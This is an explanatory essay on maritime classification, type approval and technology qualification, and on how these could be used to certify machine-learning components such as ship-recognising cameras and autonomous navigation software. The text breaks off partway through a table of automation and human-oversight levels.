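# Type approval and ship classification as a model for certifying machine-learning components and AI agents

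## How ships, offshore plant and their equipment are approved

A classification society writes technical rules for ships and offshore units, checks designs against them and surveys the ships and units in service. One of its tools is type approval, in which it examines a product's design, tests a sample and then accepts every item the manufacturer builds to that design. DNV, based in Norway, and Bureau Veritas, based in France, are two of the best-known societies, and both also certify equipment for the energy industry.

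Ship equipment used to do only what engineers had designed or programmed it to do. Manufacturers now also sell equipment whose behaviour comes from machine learning, such as cameras that recognise other vessels. By 2022, *VerifAI*, a study by Koch, Stach and colleagues for the German Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency, had reviewed 18 AI-assisted products from 16 companies, from berthing aids to fully autonomous container ships. Whether classification and type approval can work for such products depends on what these methods assume, and the assumptions are easiest to see in equipment that the methods already handle well.

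### Insurers, societies and flag states

In 1760 the marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess the ships they were asked to insure, according to *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). The committee's earliest surviving register covers 1764 to 1766. Every year the committee graded each ship's hull A, E, I, O or U, and its equipment G, M or B, for good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced G, M and B, which is where the expression "A1" comes from.

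The idea spread to other insurance markets. Bureau Veritas opened in Antwerp in 1828, and Lloyd's Register became an independent society with published construction rules in 1834. Norway's insurance societies agreed on common construction rules in the late 1850s, and Det Norske Veritas, now DNV, was founded in 1864.

The grades have mostly gone. A ship today is either in class or out of it, though an owner can apply for a class notation, a code that records an additional capability or standard. The insurer of 1764 got an opinion on how good a particular ship was that year, whereas a modern society finds only that the ship complies with its rules. IACS insists in its information paper that this is no warranty of safety or seaworthiness, since the society has no control over how the owner crews, runs and maintains the ship between surveys. *Classification Societies in a Nutshell*, an IACS leaflet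 for general readers, is less reliable on this point because it says that members can "guarantee" that ships are safe.

To class a new ship, the society reviews the plans, sends surveyors to the shipyard and to the factories that make key components such as engines and generators, and attends the sea trials. It then surveys the ship on a five-year cycle, with a general examination every year, a closer one around the middle of the cycle, and a renewal survey at the end that can take several weeks. If the owner misses the window for an annual survey, the society automatically suspends the ship's class.

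Surveyors visually examine a ship, though not all of it, and check selected parts in detail. They choose those parts based on long experience of where ships of a given age corrode, crack or wear. Between surveys, the society depends on the owner to report damage.

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the state that registered it, and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges that state to exercise control over the ship in technical matters. The detailed requirements are in conventions that governments agreed at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The most important here is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Many flag states lack the experts or the worldwide presence to inspect their own fleets, so they authorise "recognised organisations", usually classification societies, to do it for them. Maritime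 Page counts 190 recognised organisations in the IMO's database, many of them without any current authorisation, while the American Bureau of Shipping alone acts for roughly 90 flag states.

IACS is the classification societies' association. Seven societies founded it in 1968, and it now has twelve members, whose rules cover more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage, according to Maritimafrica's *Classification Societies in the Maritime Industry*. IACS does not class ships itself. Its members agree on "unified requirements", technical minimums that each society then writes into its own rules. A society may set stricter rules, and it may declare a reservation against a requirement if it gives technical reasons. IACS describes classification as the main means of "practical self-regulation of the maritime industry", which is fair because private bodies write most of the engineering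 detail.

### Rules, approvals, certificates and guidance

People in the industry speak loosely of equipment as "certified" or "class approved". Four different instruments hide behind such phrases.

Class rules are the technical requirements that a classification society issues and that a unit must meet to hold the society's class. They cover hull strength, propulsion, steering, power generation and the auxiliary systems that keep essential services running. They generally exclude matters such as crew numbers and life-saving appliances. DNV's *Certification of materials and components* calls classification "legally optional, but commercially indispensable", because flag states, ports, insurers, charterers and banks all expect it. SOLAS does, though, require a ship to meet either the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society or national standards of equivalent safety.

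A classification society issues type approval to a manufacturer for the design of a product, not for a ship, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same design again for each customer. Type approval is compulsory where the class rules require it, and otherwise a manufacturer may seek it as a selling point. DNV also offers it for oil and gas products unrelated to class, under a service specification for that industry (DNV, 2018).

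The flag state, or a society signing on its behalf, issues statutory certificates. A statutory certificate is legally binding and attests that the ship complies with the conventions and with national law on matters such as stability, pollution, navigational aids and fire. Class and statutory work overlap because the flag state often accepts a class survey as proof on the same point. When a society suspends or withdraws class, the flag state generally also invalidates the ship's statutory certificates for construction and equipment.

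A recommended practice is published guidance on a sound method, and it is not binding until a contract, a rule or an authority adopts it. DNV has issued many, including one on assuring AI-enabled systems. Another describes technology qualification, a way of showing that technology no rule covers will work within stated limits. A single document can also be mandatory for some ships and guidance for others. IACS members must apply the current unified requirement on ship software to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024, but it is non-mandatory guidance for ships contracted earlier.

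### A pump controller from application to survey

That requirement, IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), also determines how closely a classification society examines a piece of software. IACS sorts ship systems into three categories by what happens when they fail. Failure in category I leads to no dangerous situation, failure in category II could eventually lead to one, and failure in category III could do so immediately. A cabin entertainment system is in category I, and steering control is in category III. Suppose a manufacturer makes a controller for the pumps of a fuel oil treatment system, which IACS gives as an example of category II.

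The manufacturer applies to a classification society. On DNV's portal, it describes the scope of the work, for which DNV's *TA/TE* instructions give the example of the initial type approval of a pump series. According to DNV's *Type approval scheme* (2021), the next steps are normally a design assessment, type testing, a survey and the issue of a certificate.

The manufacturer submits drawings, data sheets and test procedures for the design assessment. For a category II computer-based system, the society must also approve a description of the system's functions, performance, interfaces and hardware, including a list of possible failures and the system's response to each. DNV advises manufacturers to finish this assessment before they build or test anything, to avoid doing the work twice.

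A laboratory then tests the sample. IACS's *Test Specification for Type Approval* (2023) lists 21 items for control and monitoring equipment. (The figures here come from that document, the ninth revision. The tenth, IACS's *UR E10 Test Specification for Type Approval* (2024), has been in force since 1 January 2026.) The laboratory runs the controller for 16 hours at 55 °C, or at 70 °C if it will be installed in a hot console. It exposes the controller to two 24-hour cycles of damp heat at 95% humidity and shakes it at up to 100 Hz, or much harder if it will be mounted on a diesel engine. It cuts the power three times for 30 seconds each and checks whether the program or the stored data have been corrupted. It sprays equipment for exposed positions with salt mist four times and stores it for a week after each spraying. It also tests the equipment with electrostatic discharges, voltage surges,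 radio interference and a flame.

The performance test is the only item on the list that mainly tests the controller's intended function. IACS leaves the manufacturer to draw up the programme for this test from the product's specification and the relevant rules. In most of the environmental tests, the laboratory repeats only a "functional test", a simplified check that the heat or vibration has done no harm. This division of effort is sensible for a pump controller because its function is clear and easy to test. It should start the standby pump when the pressure drops, and a tester can trigger that by closing a valve. It is less certain whether a hot engine room or a voltage surge will stop the controller from doing so.

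If the product passes, the society issues a type approval certificate, which is generally valid for five years, according to *Type approval and MED* by the Italian society RINA. The society also checks production during that period. In a certificate for a controller made by the engineering company ABB, DNV (2025) schedules assessments after two years and after three and a half. At each, DNV inspects samples taken at random from the production line where practicable, reviews the test records, compares the software versions with the approved documents, and checks that no change in design or components has affected the approval.

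In DNV's scheme, the controller needs both type approval, which verifies the design, and a product certificate, which verifies the unit, before it can go on board. DNV's *Alternative certification process for control and monitoring systems* says that type approval never replaces the product certificate for control systems. According to IACS, this is because each vessel has its own functions, settings and installation, which somebody has to verify on the system that the vessel will get. A surveyor therefore witnesses a factory acceptance test, normally with the project's own software on the hardware that will go to sea, and the test report lists every software version. This is followed by a system acceptance test on board and then a test of all the connected systems together.

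From then on the software is under change control. Before anyone modifies it, the responsible company must analyse the impact, decide which tests the change needs and find out whether the society has to approve it first. It must be possible to return to the previous version. At the annual survey the surveyor asks for the change records. In its approval of an automation system from the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg, DNV requires a record of all software changes for as long as the system is in use on board.

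### A radar and the Marine Equipment Directive

A radar goes another way, because SOLAS covers it and IACS therefore leaves it out of its software requirement. For ships under the flag of an EU state, the governing text is the European Union's *Directive 2014/90/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Marine Equipment Directive. Under it a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the task, assesses the equipment against the international requirements. Classification societies often act as notified bodies, DNV among them. The directive offers five procedures, or modules:

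- Module B is type examination. The manufacturer applies to a single notified body with technical documents that include a risk analysis. The notified body examines the design and tests either a specimen of the whole product or specimens of its critical parts. It also records which elements follow the applicable standards and which do not.
- Module D is quality assurance of production. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system for making, inspecting and testing the product, returns periodically, and may turn up unannounced.
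- Module E is quality assurance of the product. The audit works in the same way but covers only final inspection and testing.
- Module F is product verification. The notified body tests every unit, or else a random sample from each homogeneous lot. If it accepts the lot, it approves all the units in it except those that failed.
- Module G is unit verification, for equipment that a manufacturer makes singly or in small quantities. The notified body examines the documents and tests the actual product.

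Article 15 of the European Union directive requires equipment that has gone through module B to go through D, E or F as well before it reaches the market, while G can be used alone. The radar's maker would typically choose B and D, and only after completing both may it apply the wheel mark, the sign of conformity that looks like a ship's wheel.

Two certificates show this dependence. In June 2026, DNV (2026) issued a five-year module B certificate for a voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, on condition that the maker affix the mark only once the production module is in place. DNV's UK company issued the British counterpart on the same day (DNV, 2026), and that certificate lapses if the maker changes the approved type without notice and agreement.

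Modules D, E and F all address the risk that a production unit, such as a radar, will differ from the specimen tested in the laboratory. Module G does not need to, because the tested unit is the one delivered.

The energy industry developed much the same arrangement. For a wind turbine, a certifier evaluates the design, reviews tests of the blades and of a complete turbine, inspects the manufacturing, and issues a type certificate for the model. The certificate applies to stated wind conditions rather than a particular site, which project certification covers separately.

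### A component that learned its behaviour

Koch and colleagues tried out their ideas on an invented product, a camera system mounted on a ship's foremast. It takes 15 pictures a second, finds the ships in them and shows their bearings on a screen on the bridge.

The developers collect a large number of pictures and mark the ships in them, because no programmer could write down what a ship looks like from every angle and distance. Their model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm runs the pictures through the formula, compares the answers with the marks and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this many times. This process is called training, and making models this way is called machine learning. The resulting part of the camera system is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather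 than from written instructions.

Developers can leave a model's parameters unchanged once training ends, and a model whose parameters do not change after approval is called frozen. Koch and colleagues note that its behaviour is reproducible, so the same picture always gives the same answer. In that respect it is like the pump controller. It can still become less accurate in service because the scenes in front of the camera change. This is usually called drift.

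The data sheet for the imaginary camera specifies that it will recognise 95% of all ships and that fewer than 5% of its detections will be of things that are not ships. These figures apply only to cargo ships, in daylight and clear visibility, while the vessel carrying the camera rolls no more than 5° and pitches no more than 3°. For the sample tests, the IACS specification requires the laboratory to tilt equipment by 22.5° to each side, with a period of ten seconds, to check whether it keeps working. A camera with no moving parts would normally be exempt, and would probably pass if tested, because tilting does not affect its electronics. But its ability to find ships is limited to 5° of roll, and the manufacturer's own performance test is the only item on the list that would reveal this.

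Koch and colleagues conclude that none of the directive's modules can certify such a system, and they propose a new one, module K. They are plainly right that the EU regulation listing marine equipment and its test standards had no category for AI-based systems when they wrote, and a notified body cannot test against a requirement that nobody has written. They argue less fully for the stronger claim that the modules' methods are themselves unsuitable. The wording of module B does not stop a notified body from examining the camera's documents and testing a specimen, and a factory can copy a frozen model more exactly than it can cast a pump housing. A single verdict on the whole procedure is therefore of limited use. Each step, from writing the requirement to the survey in service, needs its own assessment of what it assumes about the product and whether a learned component satisfies that assumption.

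## Writing requirements for technology without precedent

A classification society approves a product against a requirement, so someone has to write the requirement first. Engineers wrote the requirements for most ship equipment long ago and have revised them ever since. Bureau Veritas (2020) states in its general conditions that its rules take account of the "currently available and proven technical minimum requirements" at the time of writing. No proven minimum exists for a camera system trained to recognise ships.

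### How rules accumulate experience

A prescriptive rule specifies the solution. It gives the thickness of a plate or the temperature of a test, and the surveyor checks that the product complies. Much of the rule's value is that designers can avoid an accident without knowing about the failures that led the classification society to choose the number.

In May 2026, the IMO approved draft amendments to its code for gas carriers that incorporate ten years of agreed interpretations. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes this as turning operating experience into clearer requirements. NORSOK D-010, the Norwegian standard for offshore wells, is updated in a similar way. It requires each barrier in a well to meet a table of acceptance criteria. According to Offshore Norge's *Recommended practice for qualification of new technology and barrier elements*, the 2021 revision added a table for a plug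 that crews make by perforating the casing, washing behind it and pumping in cement. Anyone who wants to use a barrier that has no table must write one, at whatever level of detail they choose.

When DNV was still called DNV GL, it faced a lack of experience with 3D-printed metal parts. According to its *Additive manufacturing* (2017), no printed material or process had yet been qualified for use at sea. The statistics of traditional products are well known, so a few samples can represent a large population. Printed parts, however, vary with the machine, powder, build direction and shape, and even parts from a single print run are largely independent of each other.

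DNV GL described three options. The manufacturer can run thousands of tests over several years to establish the statistics from scratch. It can show with moderate testing that the new material is equivalent to one that is already qualified. Or it can predict the part's performance with a computer model and check the prediction with a few tests, which is cheap but leaves a lot of uncertainty.

The maker of a learned camera can fully use only the first of these. The second needs an approved camera for comparison, and two networks with the same overall score may miss different ships. For the third, a metallurgist can calculate how a pore weakens a printed bracket, but nobody can yet calculate from a large network's parameters which ships it will miss.

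In the European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), a draft proposal to the IMO, EU states and the Commission argue that certifiers have no objective standard for AI in radars, chart displays and similar equipment, so they either turn applications away or approve products on inconsistent criteria. Their example, DNV's launch of its own class notations for autonomous ships, shows that one society has written separate criteria, but not that anyone has approved a bad product. The EU wants the IMO to write performance standards on subjects including data quality, robustness, human oversight and traceability, though someone would still have to work out the numerical requirements.

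### Goal-based rules and the IMO code

A rule-maker can specify the aim of a rule when nobody can specify the solution. A prescriptive rule might require a certain number of smoke detectors in an engine room, while a goal-based rule would require the ship to detect a fire there in time to fight it and leave the applicant to show how. The main example of goal-based rules in shipping is the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), or MASS Code, which took effect in non-mandatory form on 1 July 2026.

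In the preamble to its Code for autonomous ships, the IMO acknowledges that it developed its existing conventions assuming that ships have a minimum crew on board. That assumption doesn't hold for autonomous ships, where an alarm on the bridge is useless if nobody is there to hear it. The Code supplements the conventions for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). A flag state applies it where existing requirements are impracticable or insufficient for autonomous or remote operation.

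Only part III of the IMO's framework is goal-based, and parts I and II contain prescriptive provisions, according to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*. The IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), is therefore only partly accurate in calling the framework goal-based. Part II covers certificates, surveys, the approval process, risk assessment and principles for software. Part III sets a goal for each function, such as navigation, remote operation or fire protection, and lists functional requirements under each goal.

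A goal alone may do very little to define what is required. The IMO's *Proposed amendments to chapter 22* (2025), a draft from Canada, Indonesia and Japan, gave the security chapter the goal "to ensure adequate security". The IMO later moved security into part II, among the prescriptive provisions.

The applicant must supply a "concept of operations", which describes the ship and how it will work. The applicant also assesses the risks, states the ship's capabilities and limits, and defines a fallback state for the ship to enter when it can't stay within those limits. The flag state, or a recognised organisation acting for it, then inspects and tests the functions in an initial survey. The certificate comes with a record of who or what performs each task and an analysis of the gaps in existing regulation.

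The Code's general aim is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. To turn that into a requirement for the camera, somebody would need to know how often a human lookout misses a ship in the same waters and the same light. Under a prescriptive rule, the applicant would not have had to answer this question. Kei (2026), a vice president of the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry has no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation. Until it has one, two flag states could apply the same goal to the same evidence and reach different decisions. The EU states also doubt that the Code will give certifiers adequate procedures for assessing AI inside navigation equipment.

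Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the draft text, which defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention but requires human oversight and control. The adopted version keeps both provisions. They are compatible if a person supervises a system that acts without needing approval, but the applicant then has to show that the supervisor could notice and correct a mistake in time.

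The IMO plans to learn from the first ships in an "experience-building phase". Governments will submit data on how they have applied the Code, and the IMO will look for evidence that the Code needs changes. It hopes to adopt a mandatory code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, although several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The timetable has already slipped from the one given in *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023), a paper from the Japanese society ClassNK, which had a voluntary code in 2024 and a mandatory one in force in 2028. The committee that adopted the Code also ran out of time to discuss a draft framework for the experience-building phase and postponed it to its next session, in December 2026.

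### Taking a camera through technology qualification

Applicants under goal-based rules need a way to show that they have met the goal. DNV's method is technology qualification, described in its recommended practice DNV-RP-A203. The current edition is DNV (2019), amended in 2021. DNV has used the method on more than 120 technologies, from safety valves in oil wells to tidal energy systems, according to DNV's *Technology qualification*. DNV GL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2012) already had an appendix on software.

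Norwegian offshore regulations require companies to qualify new technology, and the regulator, Havtil, accepts DNV's practice as a way to do so. Havtil counts a known product in a new use as new technology. Other classification societies have similar guidance. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Notes for Technology Qualification* define the process in almost the same way as DNV's practice does, and ABS's guidance notes cover a novel concept from the first proposal through to keeping class.

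DNV's *Technology Qualification* (2021) summarises the practice and gives its steps in order. The ship-recognising camera that Koch and colleagues invented is a good test case.

The manufacturer first writes a qualification basis, which sets the requirements. For the camera, this would contain the figures on its data sheet, such as the 95% detection rate, and the conditions under which they hold. Using a neural network doesn't make these requirements harder to write, because they cover only what the camera does.

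The next step is the technology assessment, in which engineers divide the product into parts and judge how novel each one is, in itself or in its use, so that they can concentrate on what is new. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) include an example breakdown of a collision-warning system. A camera records the scene, a processor prepares the image, and a learned model looks for targets in it. Only the last two functions rely on machine learning.

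The lens, housing and processor are familiar, and the usual environmental tests cover them. Almost all the novelty is in the neural network, where breaking the system into parts is no longer useful. Training adjusts all the network's layers of simple units together, so no layer has a requirement of its own that engineers could check separately.

The threat assessment then identifies how the product could fail. Bratfos of DNV told Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine, that in principle the team investigates every fault mode and ranks them by risk to find the important ones. In a pump controller, for example, a relay may stick, so the standby pump doesn't start and the pressure falls. An engineer can trace that chain and estimate how often relays stick.

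The camera may miss a ship, report one that isn't there or detect one too late, and the team can list these effects easily. Finding the causes is harder, and of all the steps it is the most difficult to carry out for a network. Some causes come from the training data. Bureau Veritas gives the example of pictures taken mostly in daylight, which suggests that the model will be weak at night. But a network may also miss a ship because of some combination of hull colour, glare and background that nobody thought to list, and the team cannot know when its list is complete.

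The weakness carries over into the qualification plan, where the team chooses an analysis or test to address each threat. If wear threatens a seal, the laboratory opens and closes the valve many thousands of times. For the camera, the team can plan tests at various distances and in different light, but these cover only the threats it has thought of, so it also needs pictures that nobody selected with a particular weakness in mind. Kei writes that traditional testing can't capture every situation an autonomous system may meet at sea, and recommends adding simulation. Simulation can produce rare and dangerous situations, but somebody still has to choose what to simulate.

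After carrying out the plan, the team compares the results with the qualification basis. This is simple for a network, because testers can count the ships it found and missed. If the camera finds only 93% of the ships, the manufacturer modifies it and repeats the earlier steps. DNV promises faster requalification after a modification, which is reasonable for a mechanical product, since a new seal doesn't alter the valve body. But retraining can change every parameter in the network, and the new version may miss ships that the old one found. The manufacturer can keep its evidence on the housing, but it has to test the recognition again.

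Qualification therefore still gives the camera's maker an orderly procedure, with a stated aim and a record of the evidence. But the maker loses the link between a known cause of failure and the test that rules it out, so the argument for qualifying the camera depends more on test results than it would for a valve.

### DNV's guidance on AI-enabled systems

DNV has a separate recommended practice for AI, DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the September 2023 edition as current. The practice covers any system that contains or relies on at least one AI component, but not the management systems or work processes of the organisations involved.

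Operations Engineer's magazine summary, *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, lists six principles behind the document. The assessor identifies everyone with an interest in the system, argues from evidence, looks at the whole system, concentrates on the largest risks and uncertainties, divides the work into modules, and continues the assessment throughout the system's life. DNV looks at the whole system because a component's accuracy matters only through its effect on people and other equipment. For example, failing to detect a ship is less serious if the officer on watch has already seen it. DNV also notes that giving a component less autonomy doesn't always reduce risk, because the component may do the job better or faster than a person.

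Hafver (2025), a DNV researcher, explains in the presentation *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* that the document sets requirements for the assurance process, which then produces the requirements for the AI component. The camera's maker has to work out the necessary detection rate for its own case.

The maker might begin with the claim that the camera helps the officer notice ships in time. This depends on narrower claims, such as that the network finds enough ships in daylight and that the officer can read the display at a glance. The maker has to provide evidence for each claim and state its assumptions. Completing this process gives a company an "assurance module", and "assurance contracts" keep different companies' modules consistent. For example, the camera's maker could promise a certain detection rate if the lens is clean, and the shipowner's module would then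 have to show that somebody cleans it.

In March 2026 DNV published a position paper, also titled *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. The announcement lists four foundations: a model of the whole system, a modular assessment of risk, arguments that tie claims to evidence, and continuous assurance (DNV, 2026). Most of this was already in the recommended practice. In the paper, DNV puts more weight on continuous assurance and argues that a one-time assessment is no longer sufficient. In the paper's summary, DNV adds that assurance has to fit in with MLOps, the routines by which software teams deploy, monitor and update models.

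DNV exaggerates this contrast on its web page for the recommended practice, where it compares "rubber stamps" that are valid for five years with AI systems, in which each new data point can affect performance. That is true of a model that keeps learning in service, but a frozen model needs to be checked again because of drift.

### Bureau Veritas and its eighteen documents

Bureau Veritas published its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems*, numbered NI692, in October 2025. They are more concrete than DNV's principles, because they list the documents an assessor should receive:

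- Operational description: the operational context, a functional analysis, the degree of automation and human oversight, and the roles and responsibilities.
- Risk management: assessments of risk, bias and impact, the protective measures, and a plan for repeating the assessments.
- Data quality and governance: how the developers collected the data and how they prepared it.
- Model development: the design of the model and its evaluation.
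- System development: validation of the system, its technical environment and its implementation.
- Operation: monitoring and maintenance.

Most of the third and fourth groups is new for marine equipment. Approval of a pump controller, for example, involves no questions about who labelled images. For machine learning, Bureau Veritas asks where each dataset came from, why the developers chose it, what biases it may have and whether any training examples also appear in the test data.

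Ordinary type approval deals with the manufacturer, but Bureau Veritas divides the work between a "provider", which develops the system and makes it available, and a "deployer", which adapts, operates and supervises it. One company may be both. The provider documents and evaluates the model, both document the data, and the deployer validates the system with data from real operation. A manufacturer that only sells cameras therefore can't complete the file alone. This makes sense because a camera's performance depends on where it is mounted and which waters the ship sails in, but it fits badly with a certificate meant to cover every unit the factory makes.

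The Bureau Veritas guidelines include example test thresholds and forms for stating operating limits, but the provider chooses and justifies the acceptance criteria. They do not cover language models or the integration of a learned component into a larger system. The second exclusion is awkward because DNV considers a component's effects meaningful only at the level of the larger system. A manufacturer could follow Bureau Veritas on the component and DNV on the system, but it would have to reconcile their terms itself.

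### Which texts are binding

NI692 is a guidance note and uses "should" throughout, although a notice in it refers to "these rules". The notice uses that word because Bureau Veritas's general conditions define "rules" as its classification rules and other documents.

ABS published requirements for unmanned vessels in December 2026 (Schuler, 2026, *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*). They apply to vessels that normally operate without crew or passengers and are under 500 gross tons, smaller than those the MASS Code covers. They set safety objectives and functional requirements for structure, machinery, autonomous and remote control, and safe fallback. Owners of vessels shorter than 24 metres can choose either classification or independent third-party certification.

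| Text | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| IMO MASS Code | Non-mandatory international code | Autonomous and remote operation of cargo ships |
| DNV-RP-A203 | Recommended practice | Technology that existing requirements don't cover |
| DNV-RP-0671 | Recommended practice | Systems with AI components |
| Bureau Veritas NI692 | Guidance note | Machine-learning systems |
| DNV's rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships | Class rules, with notations | Autonomous and remotely operated ships |
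| ABS requirements for unmanned vessels | Requirements for class or certification | Uncrewed vessels under 500 gross tons |

The two texts in this table that deal specifically with AI are guidance. The texts an owner must satisfy to obtain class or a notation concern whole vessels and their functions.

### What an approval in principle leaves unproved

Certifiers have begun to issue approvals for autonomous navigation, but so far the prominent ones are approvals in principle. The certifier states at an early stage that it sees no evident obstacle to approving the concept later. An approval in principle doesn't permit anyone to use the product.

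In February 2026, Bureau Veritas (2026) granted an approval in principle to GAMA, navigation software from Greenroom Robotics. GAMA uses AI to combine data from several sensors, track other vessels, make decisions and control the ship. Bureau Veritas describes the approval as its first for software that enables a vessel to navigate itself. Its "design-level assessment" found the overall design principles in line with its requirements.

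Those requirements came from NI641, Bureau Veritas's guidelines for autonomous shipping. The newer NI692 guidelines had been available for four months, but Bureau Veritas did not name them as a basis for the assessment. A buyer can therefore take the approval as evidence that the architecture makes sense, but not that GAMA recognizes other vessels accurately enough or that anyone has checked its training data against NI692.

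The second case is AUTONOMAST, a kit from ST Engineering that converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. It combines radar with all-round cameras and has a collision-avoidance function. In November 2026 the company announced an approval in principle under DNV's rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships, and called it a world first under those rules. Ozberk (2026), in *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*, reports that DNV assessed remote supervision, cooperation between operators and the system, fallback behaviour and fault handling. DNV found the design feasible, with no significant technical barriers.

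This resembles an early step in technology qualification, where engineers assess novelty and look for "prohibitive obstacles" before collecting most of the evidence. Ozberk rightly warns against reading the approval as permission to operate on every vessel and every mission. Installers have put AUTONOMAST on vessels ranging from 15-metre craft to roll-on/roll-off ships. Camera height, stopping distance and steering differ greatly across that range, so somebody still has to show that the system works on each kind of vessel.

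ST Engineering's uncrewed vessels had operated for more than 10,000 hours in the busy Singapore Straits by 2024. This experience is better evidence of performance than a design review, but the total doesn't show how many ships the system missed, how often an operator had to step in or which software version was running.

### Whether to certify before standards exist

It is reasonable to ask whether classification societies should be writing requirements for AI yet. In early 2023 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) consulted experts on certification in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and medical devices. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature. A certificate attests that something meets a standard, and many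 AI standards were still drafts. CDEI doubted that voluntary schemes were developed enough for the public to use them to decide what to trust.

CDEI nevertheless wanted discussion of certification to start at once, so that standards, testing methods and certificates would fit together once they were developed. This is limited support for early certificates, because CDEI recommended only early dialogue and was thinking largely of certifying the people and firms that assess AI. The EU's complaint about inconsistent criteria shows what can go wrong when certifiers approve products before agreeing on what to test.

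Insurers at Lloyd's were grading ships some seventy years before Lloyd's Register published construction rules, which suggests that assessment can begin before requirements are written. But those grades were yearly opinions on individual ships. A type approval requires far more knowledge because it covers every unit of a design.

Societies could begin the same way with learned components, by assessing single installations for short periods in narrow conditions and recording what went wrong. They can use these records to write prescriptive rules even while the networks remain opaque. If cameras from several makers all miss small wooden boats at dusk, a society can require every later camera to pass a test on detecting them in that light, even if nobody knows why the earlier ones failed.

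## Stating what the component does and where it may be used

An approval covers a stated function within stated limits. If a classification society requires cameras to find small wooden boats at dusk, it has to define dusk, and the ship needs a way to detect it. The limits on ordinary equipment rarely cause trouble, because an instrument can measure them.

### Ratings and consequence categories

ABS has approved K-Chief and K-Safe, two control systems from Kongsberg, for functions that include alarm management, emergency shutdown, and fire and gas detection. The approval applies to a supply of 115 or 230 volts, at most 10% above or 15% below, and to temperatures from −15 to 55 °C. The cabinet has protection class IP 22, so it keeps out fingers and dripping water but not spray. ABS also lists the software releases it accepts, 8.3 and 8.5 to 8.13. An engineer can check whether an installation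 meets these conditions by measuring the voltage and temperature and looking up the software version.

IACS covers the hardware's environment in its requirement UR E10 and the safety and functions of computer-based systems in UR E22, according to ABS's *IACS UR E27 Cybersecurity Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. UR E22 contains the three consequence categories, from no danger (I) to immediate danger (III). For category I, the society normally verifies nothing and asks only for enough information to confirm the category. The vessel-specific certificate is for categories II and III.

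IACS wants the category judged separately for each vessel and offers its examples only as guidance. One of its examples of category I is closed-circuit television. If a manufacturer adds ship-recognition software to such a camera and the result only appears on a screen beside an officer who is keeping a lookout independently, category I may still be right. If the steering system acts on the result, a failure could cause a collision within minutes, and category III fits better. The software is the same in both cases, so its maker alone can't determine the category.

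The list of failures and responses that IACS requires in a system description is also hard to write for learned components. After a power cut, a controller restarts or sounds an alarm. But a neural network can miss a ship without anything in the camera registering a fault. Bureau Veritas calls this a "silent failure", and there is no response to list for it.

### Operating states and the operational design domain

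Bureau Veritas, in its guidelines for machine learning (NI692), asks for a fuller description than a rating plate gives. The description starts with a concept of operations, which covers the system's tasks, intended use, limits and the misuses the provider can foresee. The worked example is a system that navigates a ship in international waters under human supervision. Its foreseeable misuses include using it in ice or inland waters and letting it run unsupervised.

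The next document, the operational envelope, describes four states:

- Normal: the system works as intended, without faults, inside its operational design domain.
- Degraded: a fault or the weather impairs the system, but it can continue without immediate risk. In the example, a camera is offline or heavy rain obscures its view, so the system switches to a simpler model and the ship slows down.
- Fall-back: the system has left its envelope, perhaps because a storm affects both radar and lidar (laser ranging), and safeguards have brought it to a minimum-risk condition. The crew takes manual control.
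- Contingency: the system has left its envelope and the safeguards have failed to reach that condition. An emergency shutdown follows, with an alert to the remote operations centre.

The operational design domain sets the conditions for safe operation. In the example, visibility must exceed 2 nautical miles, the sensors must deliver at least 90% of their data, the link to shore must be live, and there must be no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles. These figures are illustrations, not requirements.

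The example envelope is wider than the domain. It permits operation in fog, though not in heavy fog, and meteorologists define fog as visibility below a kilometre, well under the domain's limit of 2 nautical miles. Fog therefore presumably puts the system into its degraded state. An ordinary rating has one limit, so a controller at 56 °C is outside its approval. Two limits suit a navigation system better, because switching it off in a busy strait may be more dangerous than running it slowly.

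A system can meet all its numerical criteria and still fail. Bureau Veritas gives an example log of one hour in heavy rain, with the system in its degraded state. All the sensors were active, 92% of the data arrived, and the delay, error rate and confidence were within their criteria. Yet two minutes in, radar noise caused a false collision warning and the crew switched to manual control. The 92% includes any data that arrived, whether or not they were correct.

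The error rate in that log is another difficulty, because nobody can calculate it at sea without something to compare the output with, such as radar or the position reports that other ships transmit. The society has some leverage, because the deployer's runtime criteria need its agreement. Bureau Veritas mentions a maximum error rate of 0.3 as one it might reject.

### Automation and human oversight

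The consequences of a failure also depend on whether a person is watching. Bureau Veritas therefore asks for two codes, one for how much the system does and one for how closely people oversee it.

| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Human operated | The system takes no action |
| A1 | Human directed | The system gives analyses or recommendations but takes no action |
| A2 | Human delegated | The system acts once an operator has approved its decision |
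| A3 | Human supervised | The system acts without approval and always informs the operator |
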